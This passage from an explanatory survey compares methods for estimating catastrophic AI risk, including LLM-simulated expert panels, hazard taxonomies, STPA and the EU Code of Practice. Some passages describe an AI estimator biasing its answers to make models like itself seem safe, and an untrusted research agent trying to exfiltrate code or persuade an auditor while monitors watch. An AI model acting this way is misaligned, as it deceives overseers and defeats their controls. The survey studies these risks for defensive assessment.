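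Companies that monitor cyber attacks could provide another check. Murray and colleagues say one of their risk models predicts that ransomware attacks per group will rise substantially once AI models saturate BountyBench, enough for these companies to notice. Murray and colleagues would treat a failed prediction as a reason to review the risk model. If the risk model predicts ten times the damage and consistently collected yearly figures show no change, some part of the model is probably wrong. They recommend recording the abilities of the best open and the best closed AI models at the time, because criminals can use the two differently.

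Even without outcomes to compare against, analysts can find out which inputs matter. In a *sensitivity analysis*, they change one input at a time and see how much the result changes. In the ransomware scenario, this would show that the chance of payment matters less than the number of groups. The workshop participants also suggested checking whether the factors keep the same ranking when different experts supply the estimates. Jackson and colleagues stress that a risk model can pass both tests and still describe the world poorly.

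In a related analysis, Barrett et al. found that all four factors contribute about equally to the uncertainty in the total, so better data on any one of them would leave most of that uncertainty in place.

Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several risk models on different assumptions. Two models might give different estimates of annual damage but both show that one defence is worth more than another, which may be all a decision-maker needs to know. This shared result would be more convincing if different people had built the models from different data. Murray and colleagues warn that two methods can produce the same result and both be wrong.

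### Why not ask for the total?

SaferAI's approach assumes that experts do better when they estimate many small steps than when they estimate the annual damage directly. Some people in AI safety disagree and would rather show the experts everything known about a new model, not just its scores on two benchmarks, and ask how much damage it will cause in a year. The experts could still explain their reasoning, with calculations if they liked.

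An expert who answers that question can take anything into account. Profitable attacks may attract more criminals, victims may spend more on security, the easiest targets may run out, and governments may step in. AI may also help companies find flaws in their own software first. SaferAI's risk models leave out most of these effects, any of which could change the total more than adjusting the estimate for one step of an attack by a few percentage points would. Engineers know how the parts of a nuclear power plant fit together, so they learn something new from the calculation itself. Critics doubt that people learn nearly as much from multiplying the factors of a cyber attack.

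SaferAI's researchers reply that experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier to think about and agreed on them more readily. They also cite research from the 1980s and 1990s in which breaking a question into parts improved estimates, though they accept that this may not hold for AI.

However, agreement on the steps is a weak argument, because experts who agree on them can still disagree about the overall risk. Suppose two experts agree that AI will triple the number of successful attacks if companies do nothing. One thinks companies will respond quickly and losses will rise by only 20%. The other expects them to do very little. A risk model with fixed defences gives a threefold increase for both, which hides their disagreement about how companies will respond and how much losses will rise.

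A better answer, from SaferAI, is that experts asked about the total may have different attacks in mind. If one is thinking of small companies and another of power grids, readers can learn little about AI from the gap between their answers. Narrow questions make it easier to separate such misunderstandings from real differences of opinion. A single total also can't help a company choose between better backups and faster security updates.

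The detailed method therefore seems better suited to choosing defences, while the critics have the stronger case on the size of the total, at least until the risk models include how defenders and criminals react. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that assuming fixed defences is a serious weakness. They would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct ones to correct the detailed ones, but so far they have lacked the time and money. Asking for the total at each capability level would add only a few questions to the 50 that a panel already answers in each round. If the two totals differed widely, the experts could explain what they think the risk model has left out.

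## Can language models replace the experts?

Barrett et al. needed thousands of estimates for their nine scenarios, but their human panel covered only one. For the other eight, they used a language model to simulate the experts.

More money would only partly solve the shortage. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought meaningful estimates require people who understand both AI and the type of attack, and few people do. Murray and colleagues expect even fewer people to understand both AI and biological weapons, since biology has less in common with AI than cyber security does. Professional forecasters are easier to find, but the workshop participants weren't sure forecasters could judge questions such as how much a model's coding skill helps with one step of a cyber attack.

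Expert studies are also slow. A typical three-round Delphi study takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026). The paper also mentions a risk assessment of five American nuclear power plants, published in 1990, that took several hundred experts several years. A power plant changes little in that time, but AI companies may replace their models before a panel finishes assessing them.

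### How the simulated panel works

SaferAI's simulated panel has five members, all played by Claude Sonnet 4.5 using detailed profiles written by an earlier Claude model. One is a "red team operator" who has led simulated attacks on large companies, values stealth and judges an attack by what works in practice. An earlier study with two of the same authors, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), used 50 brief profiles, including one of a macroeconomist. SaferAI used fewer, longer profiles to save computing time and concentrate on cyber security.

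For each estimate, the model first analyses the benchmark task, identifying what skills an AI system would need to solve it and how a system with those skills could help a real attacker. SaferAI added this stage because benchmarks often describe a task in a single sentence or paragraph. For Cybench, the model also receives the fastest human team's solve time.

The model then makes an estimate in the role of the expert. It sets the lowest and highest plausible values, checks for over- or underconfidence, and considers what the proposed change would mean in practice. For example, raising the chance of initial access from 60% to 75% would mean 30 more break-ins for every 200 attempts, and the model has to assess whether that is realistic. It then gives a final answer with reasons.

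Human experts discuss their answers and estimate again, but the simulated experts answer only once. Barrett et al. tried a second round and found that it didn't significantly change the quality of the estimates. This may be because discussion adds little in general, or because the five simulated experts were copies of one model and so had little new information to share.

### SaferAI's tests

Murray and colleagues summarise four tests of the method:

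1. The model read descriptions of Cybench tasks and predicted how long the fastest human team had needed. Its predictions reflected real differences in difficulty.
2. It estimated the chance of success at one step of an attack for AI systems of different abilities. The estimates generally rose with the difficulty of the task that the system could solve.
3. The researchers changed the attackers' skill and the strength of the defences, and the estimates moved in the right direction.
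4. They compared the estimates with those of two groups of human experts. The model came close to one group, in both its numbers and its reasons.

They also checked whether the estimates depended on the choice of benchmark. Some AI models have known scores on both Cybench and BountyBench, so estimates based on either score should be about the same. The estimates were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. That margin is fairly large, given that in the ransomware scenario the simulated experts expected the 2025 models to raise the chance of success at each step by only 2 to 11 points. The check also assumes that the two benchmarks measure the same ability, although Barrett et al. assign them to different steps because they test different skills.

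An estimator can be consistent without being accurate. A bathroom scale that reads 30% too low would pass similar tests, since it would give heavier people higher readings and give the same person the same reading twice.

The comparison with the human ransomware panel is more informative. Barrett et al. found that the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, were up to 70% lower than the human panel's. The simulated experts also differed less from each other and expressed less uncertainty, especially about more capable AI. They sometimes expected a more capable AI system to help attackers less than a less capable one.

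The two panels' probabilities match closely partly because both panels saw the same baselines. If a step already succeeds 80% of the time, two estimates that allow for some improvement must both fall between 80% and 100%. Panels that nearly agree on the probability of every step can still differ more than tenfold on the total damage, because the estimates are multiplied together. If the simulated experts put five probabilities 6% lower than the human experts and three quantities 50% lower, their estimate of the total damage would be 0.94⁵ × 0.5³, or about 9% of the human one.

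SaferAI compared the simulated experts with a full human panel in this one scenario and then relied on them in eight others, including attacks by states. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) discuss a similar "validate-then-simulate" approach in research on human behaviour. They find little consensus on what would show that AI stand-ins for people are valid.

### Scalable Delphi

Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels on questions with known answers. They took published results from three cyber security benchmarks, Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym, and hid one score at a time. Five simulated experts then estimated the missing score from the remaining scores and descriptions of the AI agents that earned them. Fritz is also a co-author of Barrett et al., so the two projects are not entirely independent.

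When GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 played the experts, the correlation between estimated and true scores was 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect match. The estimates were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other scores. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation fell below zero on Cybench and CyberGym. Revealing the agents' names restored most of the accuracy, so the estimates seem to have depended heavily on the models' prior knowledge of other AI systems.

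These results are good, but the task is much easier than the one SaferAI sets its experts. Here the panel fills a gap in a table of known scores, whereas nobody has a table showing how often criminals succeed with AI models of different abilities. The largest error on CyberGym came where the hidden agent had done better than every agent the panel knew about, and experts who estimate the effect of a future model are always in that position.

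Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three human studies, this time with a second round of estimates after a model summarised the group's answers anonymously. One was the Cybench pilot by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, in which the experts had split into two groups. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the more worried group's by 5 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed by 16.6 points. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates were higher still. SaferAI's simulated experts, by contrast, seem to have matched the more cautious experts. When people disagree this much, a simulated panel can match "the experts" by agreeing with either group, and the choice of model and instructions may determine which.

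The results were similar for the quantities in the ransomware scenario. SaferAI's simulated experts gave lower estimates than the human panel, but in Lorenz and Fritz's study GPT-5.1 stayed fairly close to the human medians, and Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than those medians for more capable AI. The comparison isn't exact, because medians give less weight to the few very high human estimates.

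One gap turned out to be a misunderstanding. The experts had to estimate the average ransom among victims who pay, which is $550,000 without AI. The briefing also said that 30% of victims pay, and most of the simulated experts multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human medians. (The human expert who gave a figure a third of the baseline may have made the same mistake.)

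Reconvening a human panel over one ambiguous question would have cost far more. But this mistake was easy to notice because the answers fell below the baseline. If an ambiguity had tripled the estimates instead, the increase could have looked like an effect of AI.

In the third study, climate scientists had estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. Lorenz and Fritz conclude from all three studies that simulated panels give estimates close to those of human panels near known values, but diverge from them on longer extrapolations. But for 2050, the nearest date in the sea-level study, both models' medians under high warming were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120. For 2300, one model's median was 2.6 times the other's.

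The five profiles also add less variety than five people would. In the first round of the ransomware study, different profiles on the same model gave answers 2.4 percentage points apart, while the same profile on different models gave answers 4.8 points apart. After the simulated experts received a summary of the group's answers, the gap between profiles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models hardly changed. SaferAI's five profiles all ran on one model, so they are closer to a single opinion than to five. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Using models from several developers would probably help more than writing more profiles.

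### Forecasting events

Language models have a stronger record at predicting future events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the best models now approach the accuracy of superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test that compares forecasts by AI systems and people. AIRO, a dashboard launched in September 2026, publishes weekly forecasts by several leading models of catastrophic risks from AI, biology and cyberattacks. Each model searches the web and gives its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The models also forecast how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected.

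AIRO asks a language model directly for the probability of a catastrophe, much as SaferAI's critics want to ask human experts for the total damage. Since a model doesn't get tired, analysts could easily collect both kinds of estimate from it.

Accuracy on ForecastBench is only indirect evidence that a model can estimate the probability of a step in an attack. An election forecast can soon be checked against the result. But as Lorenz and Fritz explain, the chance that a criminal group using a certain AI model can break into a certain kind of company is a rate under assumed conditions. If one such group succeeds, the true rate could still be 20% or 90%. Jackson and colleagues add that ForecastBench has not yet covered the technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

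Forecasts of rare catastrophes are also hard to check, even though the event is defined. The post announcing the dashboard, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), cites human experts who gave an AI-related catastrophe a 0.3% chance of happening by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. If nothing happens by 2030, a forecaster who said 3% will look almost as good as one who said 0.3%, despite predicting ten times the risk.

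### Can a model assess its own kind?

Jackson and colleagues also object that using simulated experts is circular, because the estimators are the same kind of system as those being assessed. The two overlap almost completely in SaferAI's study, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated the experts and its own Cybench score helped define what current AI could do. Language models also wrote the experts' profiles and ranked the BountyBench tasks by difficulty.

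The simplest danger is that different models may miss the same risks. If the training data contains little about how criminals use AI, the estimator may overlook some of those uses, and so may another model trained on similar text. A more serious possibility is that a model recognises a risk assessment and biases its answers, for example to make systems like itself seem safe to release. Jackson and colleagues think the risk of such bias may grow as models become more capable and better at recognising when someone is evaluating them.

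The results so far don't point to deliberate understatement. SaferAI's simulated experts gave lower estimates than human experts, but Opus 4.1 often gave higher ones. Like some human experts, the simulated experts also doubted that one can infer much about real attacks from success in hacking competitions. Still, analysts couldn't tell from a low estimate alone whether the model had lowered it deliberately.

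Policymakers may distrust even accurate simulated experts, because human experts have institutional standing that software lacks. Lorenz and Fritz argue that a simulated panel is easier to audit, since an analyst can inspect every instruction, reason and revision. But these reasons may explain little about the experts' estimates. When Lorenz and Fritz sorted the human and simulated experts' reasons into 11 patterns of argument, the patterns accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the estimates beyond what the panel and the question explained.

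Jackson and colleagues suggest a hybrid in which people oversee the models' estimates. SaferAI partly did this, but its single reviewer missed the two implausible declines in damage. One person is probably not enough to check thousands of numbers. Because experts are scarce, it might be better to have them estimate the quantities, where simulated panels are weakest, and check only a sample of the probabilities.

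Jackson and colleagues also describe AutoElicit, a method in which experts explain what they know in ordinary language and a model turns it into probability distributions. Its developers tested it on structured problems such as clinical predictions, but questions about attackers are much vaguer.

### Proposing missing scenarios

Simulated experts let SaferAI expand from one scenario to nine, but people still had to choose the scenarios and research the baselines. Neither SaferAI nor Lorenz and Fritz asked the simulated experts which scenarios were missing. Lorenz and Fritz intend their method for quantities that somebody has already specified. The closest precedent they cite comes from nuclear engineering, where Papakonstantinou and colleagues used AI in a Delphi-style process in 2025 to help identify reactor risks.

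Researchers could adapt Lorenz and Fritz's hidden-score test by removing one scenario from SaferAI's list, showing the other eight to a simulated panel and checking whether it proposes the missing one. But ransomware and invoice fraud appear often in models' training data, so naming those would only show that the models can reproduce known attacks. It would be more convincing if a panel proposed a type of attack that became public only after the model's training ended.

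## How do other proposals search for hazards?

SaferAI's analysts started with 560 combinations of actor, target and attack and kept nine scenarios, most of them familiar crimes. Other researchers have put more of their effort into deciding which hazards to list, and they differ mainly in where they start looking.

### Going through the system's features

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from the AI system itself. They object that current assessments keep returning to the same commonly cited risks. Their alternative is a taxonomy based on what any intelligent system needs in order to perceive the world, act in it and affect it. It has four categories:

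- *Capabilities* are things the system can do, such as planning ahead or using software tools.
- *Domain knowledge* means fields in which its expertise could be dangerous, such as the life sciences.
- *Affordances* are the conditions that let it act, including its access to tools and resources and the speed at which it runs.
- *Impact domains* are the places where harm would appear, among individuals, in society or in the natural world.

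These categories divide into ten groups and then into about 60 "aspects", such as situational awareness or access control. Two more levels below the aspects contain the hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues supply only examples at these two levels, and they expect assessors to add more from incident databases, catalogues such as MITRE ATT&CK, and suggestions from experts and language models.

An assessor takes each aspect in turn and imagines it at the highest level the system could plausibly reach, with everything else unchanged. The assessor then considers whether the system might cause harm by doing something harmful well or by failing at something useful. Wisakanto and colleagues expect the larger harms to come from competence. Ordinary tests are bad at revealing these harms because they measure how often a system fails. In deeper assessments, the assessor also looks at pairs of aspects,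 since two that seem harmless separately may be dangerous together.

### One fraud, traced in both directions

Such a taxonomy might have helped the analysts in the invented email fraud, who overlooked the model's ability to imitate the director's voice. One of the 60 aspects is "multimodal engagement", which covers working with sound and images as well as text. An assessor who has to write something under that heading would probably ask what a criminal could do with a model that speaks convincingly, and imitating a director is a fairly obvious answer. Under incompetence, the assessor might note that a company's own AI assistant could mistake a stranger for the director. By considering the voice together with "speed and scale", the assessor might also think of thousands of calls at once.

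The assessor next traces the risk pathway. Working forwards, they go from the system's ability to speak, to the imitation of a particular person, to a call that an employee believes, to a payment and a financial loss. Wisakanto and colleagues list 26 "propagation operators", ways that harm can spread or grow between steps. One is "accumulation", in which small harms add up to a large one. Another is "social effect", which might lead the assessor to consider that employees stop trusting genuine calls from their colleagues, a harm that has little to do with the stolen money.

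The assessor works backwards from the payment and asks what must have gone wrong. In the earlier fault tree, a phone call to the supplier blocked every route to the loss, so the assessor has to explain why nobody made that call. One possible reason is that someone rang using the director's faked voice and said it wasn't necessary. The faked voice can therefore be used both as a new way to ask for money and as a way around the best safeguard. Forward tracing alone could easily have missed the second use.

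The taxonomy does not guarantee either discovery. "Multimodal engagement" is a broad heading, and an assessor might list only "forged photographs" under it. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that people may anchor on the categories and examples they see. They also set no general rule for how thoroughly to search an aspect, because they think this depends on the aspect and the information available. Assessors must record why they stopped, which is more than Campos and colleagues ask of a red team, but the assessors still decide when to stop.

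### Bands instead of exact numbers

To estimate how likely a scenario is, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest breaking it into steps. Their simplest example has three factors:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

The vertical bar means "given that".

Suppose a team wants to estimate the chance that voice fraud using a certain model will cost companies at least $10 million in the next year. The team thinks there is a 90% chance that the model can imitate a voice well enough, a 50% chance that criminals will use it for fraud if it can, and a 20% chance that losses will then reach $10 million. The probability of the scenario is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09, or 9%.

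The team reports a likelihood band, "1 in 100 to 1 in 10", instead of 9%. Most of the bands cover a factor of ten. Severity has six levels, from at least one death or $10 million in damage up to at least 500 million deaths. A table converts each combination of likelihood and severity into a risk level between 0 and 9, and the voice fraud is rated 4.

If a colleague estimated the last factor at 30% instead of 20%, the probability would rise to 13.5%. That falls in the next band, but the risk level would still be 4. Wisakanto and colleagues chose such coarse steps because they consider exact probabilities for unprecedented events to be false precision.

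The drawback is that very different risks can share a level. At the lowest severity, level 4 covers everything from a 1% chance of losing $10 million, an expected loss of $100,000, to a near-certain loss of almost $200 million. An AI model could therefore double the expected damage from a crime without changing the crime's risk level. The levels are useful for sorting a long list of risks, but a company choosing between two safeguards would need finer estimates, such as those SaferAI's panels try to produce.

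The three-factor formula also works best for deliberate misuse. Wisakanto and colleagues discuss hospitals that come to rely on AI diagnoses consistently biased against one group of patients. Nobody misuses the AI in that case, so the assessor would have to replace the middle factor with other steps, such as other hospitals adopting similar systems.

When team members disagree, they compare their reasons and may revise their estimates. The team then keeps the highest estimate that seems well justified. The overall score is the highest risk level in the assessment. This protects against understating a danger, but it also lets one very worried assessor with a plausible argument determine the score.

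Wisakanto and colleagues have turned the method into a spreadsheet and asked experts from other high-risk fields to comment on it. The reviewers liked the breakdown into steps and the tracing in both directions, and they asked for exercises to help assessors calibrate their judgement. The 2025 paper announces case studies but contains no completed assessment of an AI system, so there is no result yet to compare with SaferAI's nine scenarios. The comments show only that experienced people find the approach sensible.

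### Seven dimensions of a catastrophe

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, starts from types of catastrophe and does not estimate probabilities. Chin describes each type along seven dimensions:

| Dimension | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Intent | Someone means to cause harm, or nobody does |
| Competency | The AI succeeds at something harmful, or fails at something useful |
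| Entity | The risk comes from people, from AI, or from both |
| Polarity | One AI agent is involved, or several interact |
| Linearity | Causes follow one another directly, or through feedback loops and cascades |
| Reach | Harm stays mostly with those involved, or spills over to others |
| Order | Harm is a direct effect of AI, or a consequence of an earlier effect |

Chin applies these to six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber attack, sudden loss of control over an AI system, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. For each, a flowchart leads from a hazard through an event to the harm, and shows where someone could intervene.

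In the flowcharts, the hazard is often something other than a dangerous capability. The hazard for environmental damage is data centres that use a lot of energy. For geopolitical conflict, it is an unstable international situation, in which Chin thinks almost any event could start a war. Gradual loss of control begins with the abilities of AI systems, but these are the general abilities that make the systems useful, so nobody is likely to remove them. Chin concludes that model developers can't control many of these risks. A company could test its models thoroughly for dangerous capabilities and learn almost nothing about these risks.

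An analyst could also use the dimensions to search for hazards. Six of them have two possible values and one has three, which gives 192 combinations, and the analyst could try to think of a catastrophe for each. Chin instead chose six risks because people commonly discuss them and because their profiles differ. Still, the grid makes some omissions easier to see. For example, none of the six risks is defined by an AI system failing at its job. An analyst who noticed this might imagine several electricity companies whose AI systems all misjudge the same rare weather, so that a whole region loses power.

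Different analysts may fill in the grid differently. Chin classes weapons of mass destruction as a harm that stays mostly with those involved, although an engineered disease could kill people with no connection to the attack. Chin also rates the competency of gradual loss of control as "variable" in the discussion but "competent" in the summary, and acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective. An empty combination is therefore a useful prompt to look for a missing risk, but it is weak evidence that the list lacks one.

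### Unsafe decisions

Danger can also come from the way a company supervises its AI. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, looked for it there with *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), a method that engineers use in aviation, rail and defence. Most older methods look for parts that break. In STPA, analysts look for instructions that would be dangerous in some circumstances. They proceed in four stages:

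1. They list the losses they want to avoid and the states of the system that could lead to those losses. (STPA specialists call these states "hazards", a narrower meaning than the usual one.)
2. They draw a diagram of who controls what. A controller can be a person, a team or a computer program. The diagram shows each controller's instructions, called *control actions*, and the feedback it receives.
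3. For each control action, they ask whether it could be dangerous to leave it out, to carry it out at all, to do it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to continue it for the wrong length of time.
4. They work out why someone might act in that way.

In the email fraud, one control action is the employee's approval of a payment. If the employee withholds approval, a genuine supplier may stop delivering, and if the employee gives it, the money may go to a criminal. The approval may also come before the phone call meant to check the request, or a standing approval may stay in force after the contract has ended. An analyst who thinks only about criminals would probably miss the lost deliveries and the outdated standing approval.

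Mylius applied the method to an AI company that uses an AI agent for its own research without knowing whether it can trust the agent. Software monitors and human auditors watch for attempts to send confidential code out of the company. Mylius focused on one of 18 dangerous states in an existing threat model and studied four unsafe control actions in detail.

One possible cause is that security staff notice an attempt but delay shutting the agent down, because managers want the research finished and the staff have no authority to overrule them. Another is that a software bug stops the system from clearing the agent's memory, and nobody finds out because the system doesn't check that the memory was cleared. The agent might also persuade a human auditor to approve something suspicious.

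An analyst looking for broken parts would tend to miss a problem like the delayed shutdown, because the monitor worked and the staff saw the warning. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the more general point that a loss can still occur when every component operates properly, if the system and its surroundings are in an unfavourable state.

It is less clear how much STPA adds to another kind of careful analysis. Mylius compared the results with a published safety argument for the same set-up, but that argument was meant only as a sketch, so a longer analysis would be expected to find more. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. Mylius also cites a trial of STPA at Google, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of the company's services. They found defects, and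 finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is stronger evidence that the method is practical, though the trial did not concern the dangers of AI models.

STPA analysts also have to start with a list of losses and dangerous states. Mylius took this list from other people's work. The method then helps analysts find new causes. They can turn each dangerous state into a rule by reversing it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) gives the example that safeguards must always match or exceed the abilities of the AI model in use. If the model outgrows them, the system must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

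Such a rule applies even to abilities nobody has listed. It would have covered the model that became more dangerous once it could read long documents, though the company would still have had to notice the change.

### How the engineering tools compare

AI researchers have considered borrowing such tools for some time. In 2023, Koessler and Schuett reviewed ten risk assessment techniques from industries such as finance, aviation and nuclear power. They concluded that these would certainly not be enough to assess catastrophic risks from AI, but that AI companies should still take the straightforward step of learning from them. Touzet and colleagues went on to adapt several techniques to AI, including four that direct an analyst's attention to quite different places:

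| Tool | Where the analyst starts | What the analyst asks |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | A harmful outcome | Which combinations of causes could produce it? |
| Failure mode and effects analysis | Each part of the system | How could this part fail, and what would happen then? |
| Bow-tie diagram | One central event | What could cause it, what could follow, and what stands in the way? |
| STPA | Each control action | When would this action be unsafe? |

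Failure mode and effects analysis suits the company's payment process, because an analyst can list the ways the filter, the employee and the bank could each fail. It suits the AI model much less well. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that engineers can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers with known failure rates, but nobody can divide a neural network that way. Analysts using the method also usually consider one failure at a time, so they may miss harm that requires two failures at once. A fault tree shows such combinations better.

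A bow-tie diagram has an event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with safeguards drawn across the lines that connect them. If the event is "an employee believes the fraudster", the spam filter is on the left and the bank's attempt to recover the money is on the right. A manager can quickly see whether one side has no safeguards. The diagram is easy to explain, but the analyst must already know which event to put in the middle.

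Touzet and colleagues want scenarios that analysts can later quantify, which favours trees and bow-ties because analysts can attach probabilities to the branches. STPA produces descriptions rather than probabilities. Mylius argues that expert judgement in words may be the best available method where data are scarce and the harm could be severe. In practice, the two approaches are easy to combine. An analyst could use STPA to discover that staff might delay a shutdown, add the delay to a fault tree as another branch, and then ask a panel how often it would happen.

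### Ruling some events out

Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cyber security, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probabilistic assessments with *deterministic* requirements. A deterministic requirement rules out an unacceptable event, or demands that a system withstand a specified accident, regardless of how likely it is. They propose that AI developers likewise be required to provide firm guarantees against the most severe outcomes and to estimate the probability and severity of the rest.

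Suppose a power company decides that an AI model must never operate its switches, and therefore builds no connection between the two. It doesn't need to estimate how often the model would make a mistake or how often criminals would manage to misuse it. The ban has an advantage over an estimate because it also blocks pathways that nobody has thought of, provided they depend on that connection.

It is much harder to guarantee what a model will do than what it is connected to. Developers train a model on data instead of designing its inner workings, so they have no blueprint from which to prove that it will never help with a certain crime. Touzet and colleagues consider this a serious obstacle and call for research into AI systems whose safety can be proved. Until such systems exist, a ban on certain behaviour is closer to a target that the developer supports with tests than to a guarantee.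 Somebody still has to decide which outcomes to ban, so there is no guarantee against an unacceptable event that nobody has imagined, unless a broader ban happens to cover it.

### A network around a threshold

SaferAI's analysts follow one attack from beginning to end. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using a Bayesian network to model the wider system around a risk threshold. The uncertain quantities in the network are called *nodes*.

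For the email fraud, analysts might start by asking whether annual losses will exceed the company's limit of $250,000. They would then add factors that affect the answer, such as how persuasive the model is, how many criminals use it and whether companies check payment requests by phone. Several attacks can share a node. For example, a model that is good at conversation helps with both emails and phone calls, so evidence about this ability changes the estimates for both.

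In an invented network with three nodes, analysts think there is a 40% chance that a new model is highly persuasive. They put the chance that losses will exceed the limit at 60% if it is and 10% if it isn't. The overall chance of exceeding the limit is (0.4 × 0.6) + (0.6 × 0.1) = 30%. The model then passes a test that highly persuasive models pass 90% of the time and other models pass 20% of the time. The chance that it is highly persuasive rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 75%, and the chance of exceeding the limit rises to (0.75 × 0.6) + (0.25 × 0.1), or about 48%.

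The analysts can make this update without asking a panel to estimate every step again. The network also shows how far a test score should change their view of the harm. In practice, though, many of the network's numbers would be expert judgements of the same kind that SaferAI collects.

Analysts can use a network to look for hazards by asking what else could affect each node. They might realise, for example, that losses depend on whether banks refund victims. But a network with no node for phone calls would leave out the imitation of the director's voice, as the original email scenario did.

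The proposal is so far more a research agenda than a finished method. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* describes Bayesian networks as underexplored in AI risk management and leaves open whether researchers should build one extensive network or several, perhaps one for each class of thresholds. One large network could show how different risks affect each other, but it would need many probabilities. Smaller networks would be easier to fill in but would lose some of the connections that make the approach attractive. Wisakanto and colleagues also recommend Bayesian networks for groups of overlapping pathways, which would be a compromise between the two.

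### Long lists and short lists

All of these searches can produce more candidates than anyone has time to assess. If each of the roughly 60 aspects in Wisakanto and colleagues' taxonomy led to just one scenario, and SaferAI's panels needed a month for each, panels working one at a time would take five years. The aspects also form about 1,800 pairs and 35,000 groups of three. Wisakanto and colleagues advise against going through the larger groups one by one. They suggest that assessors draw on known and imagined threats, but the search then relies again on people's ideas, a reliance the taxonomy was meant to reduce.

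STPA lists grow quickly too. Mylius numbers the control actions in his study up to at least 24, and asking four questions about each gives nearly 100 answers for one company's use of one AI agent. Gipiškis and colleagues don't rank the risks in their catalogue. They say the risks aren't all equally important and leave each company to decide which ones matter. They also note that a safeguard can be a source of risk, so a company's list may get longer as it adds safeguards against the risks already on it.

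People who search systematically therefore also have to select hazards, but they do so later. Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to judge severity roughly and pursue the worst threats first. They also offer eleven versions of the assessment, and the shallower ones cover only the ten groups of aspects. Mylius suggests that a company which already knows its most serious dangers should concentrate on preventing those before it attempts full coverage. Selecting later lets reviewers see which entries the assessors dropped, but a quick judgement may still miss the severity of an unfamiliar danger.

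A long list with rough estimates can also mislead if readers look only at the worst entry. Suppose an assessment contains 40 scenarios of equal severity, each with a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 per year. Wisakanto and colleagues' overall score would be the same as if there were only one. But if the scenarios are independent, the chance that at least one happens in a given year is between 4% and 33%. Their report does include a table that counts the scenarios at each level of likelihood and severity, so a careful reader could work out the combined chance.

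SaferAI has the opposite problem, because it estimates nine scenarios in detail and no others. A developer could combine the two approaches by first going through a taxonomy, then asking a panel to estimate the few scenarios that look worst and keeping a rough range for each of the others. If the rough total for the others exceeded the total for the panel's scenarios, the developer would learn more from studying another scenario than from refining the panel's estimates.

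## Have developers and regulators adopted these methods?

European regulators have adopted most of the steps that SaferAI and other critics propose, but they let developers choose the methods. A developer that follows the European Union's code of practice has to search for risks, write scenarios, trace risk pathways and estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, though it may give the estimates in words. Several companies already trace pathways to cyber attack. None had published probabilities for its scenarios when SaferAI graded their frameworks in 2025.

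### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. The law presumes that a model falls in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can show compliance in other ways. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

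Four of its measures correspond closely to the steps in SaferAI's method:

| Measure | What the provider must do | What the provider can decide |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Follow "a structured process to identify the systemic risks" | How thoroughly to search |
| 2.2 | Develop "appropriate systemic risk scenarios" for each risk | How many scenarios, and in how much detail |
| 3.3 | Use "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods" | Which methods qualify |
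| 3.4 | "Estimate the probability and severity of harm" | Whether to use numbers or words |

In the Code, risk modelling means specifying the pathways by which a risk could lead to harm, which is close to what Campos and colleagues mean by it. The rules on estimation are much looser. A provider may report a probability range and a range of damage in euros, but the Code's examples also include a single word such as "moderate", so a provider that used "state-of-the-art" methods could report its estimate of the whole cyber risk in one word. The Safety & Security Chapter lists expert panels as one of eight optional ways to gather background information, along with web searches and literature reviews.

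The Code also keeps capability thresholds. For the most important risks, providers must define measurable tiers in terms of what a model can do, and they may add risk estimates. They must also justify why these tiers keep the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin for errors in their assessments. Critics had found that the companies' frameworks lacked this justification.

### Four fixed risks and an open search

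Every signatory must assess four risks, whatever its own search turns up:

- attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and materials
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyber attacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

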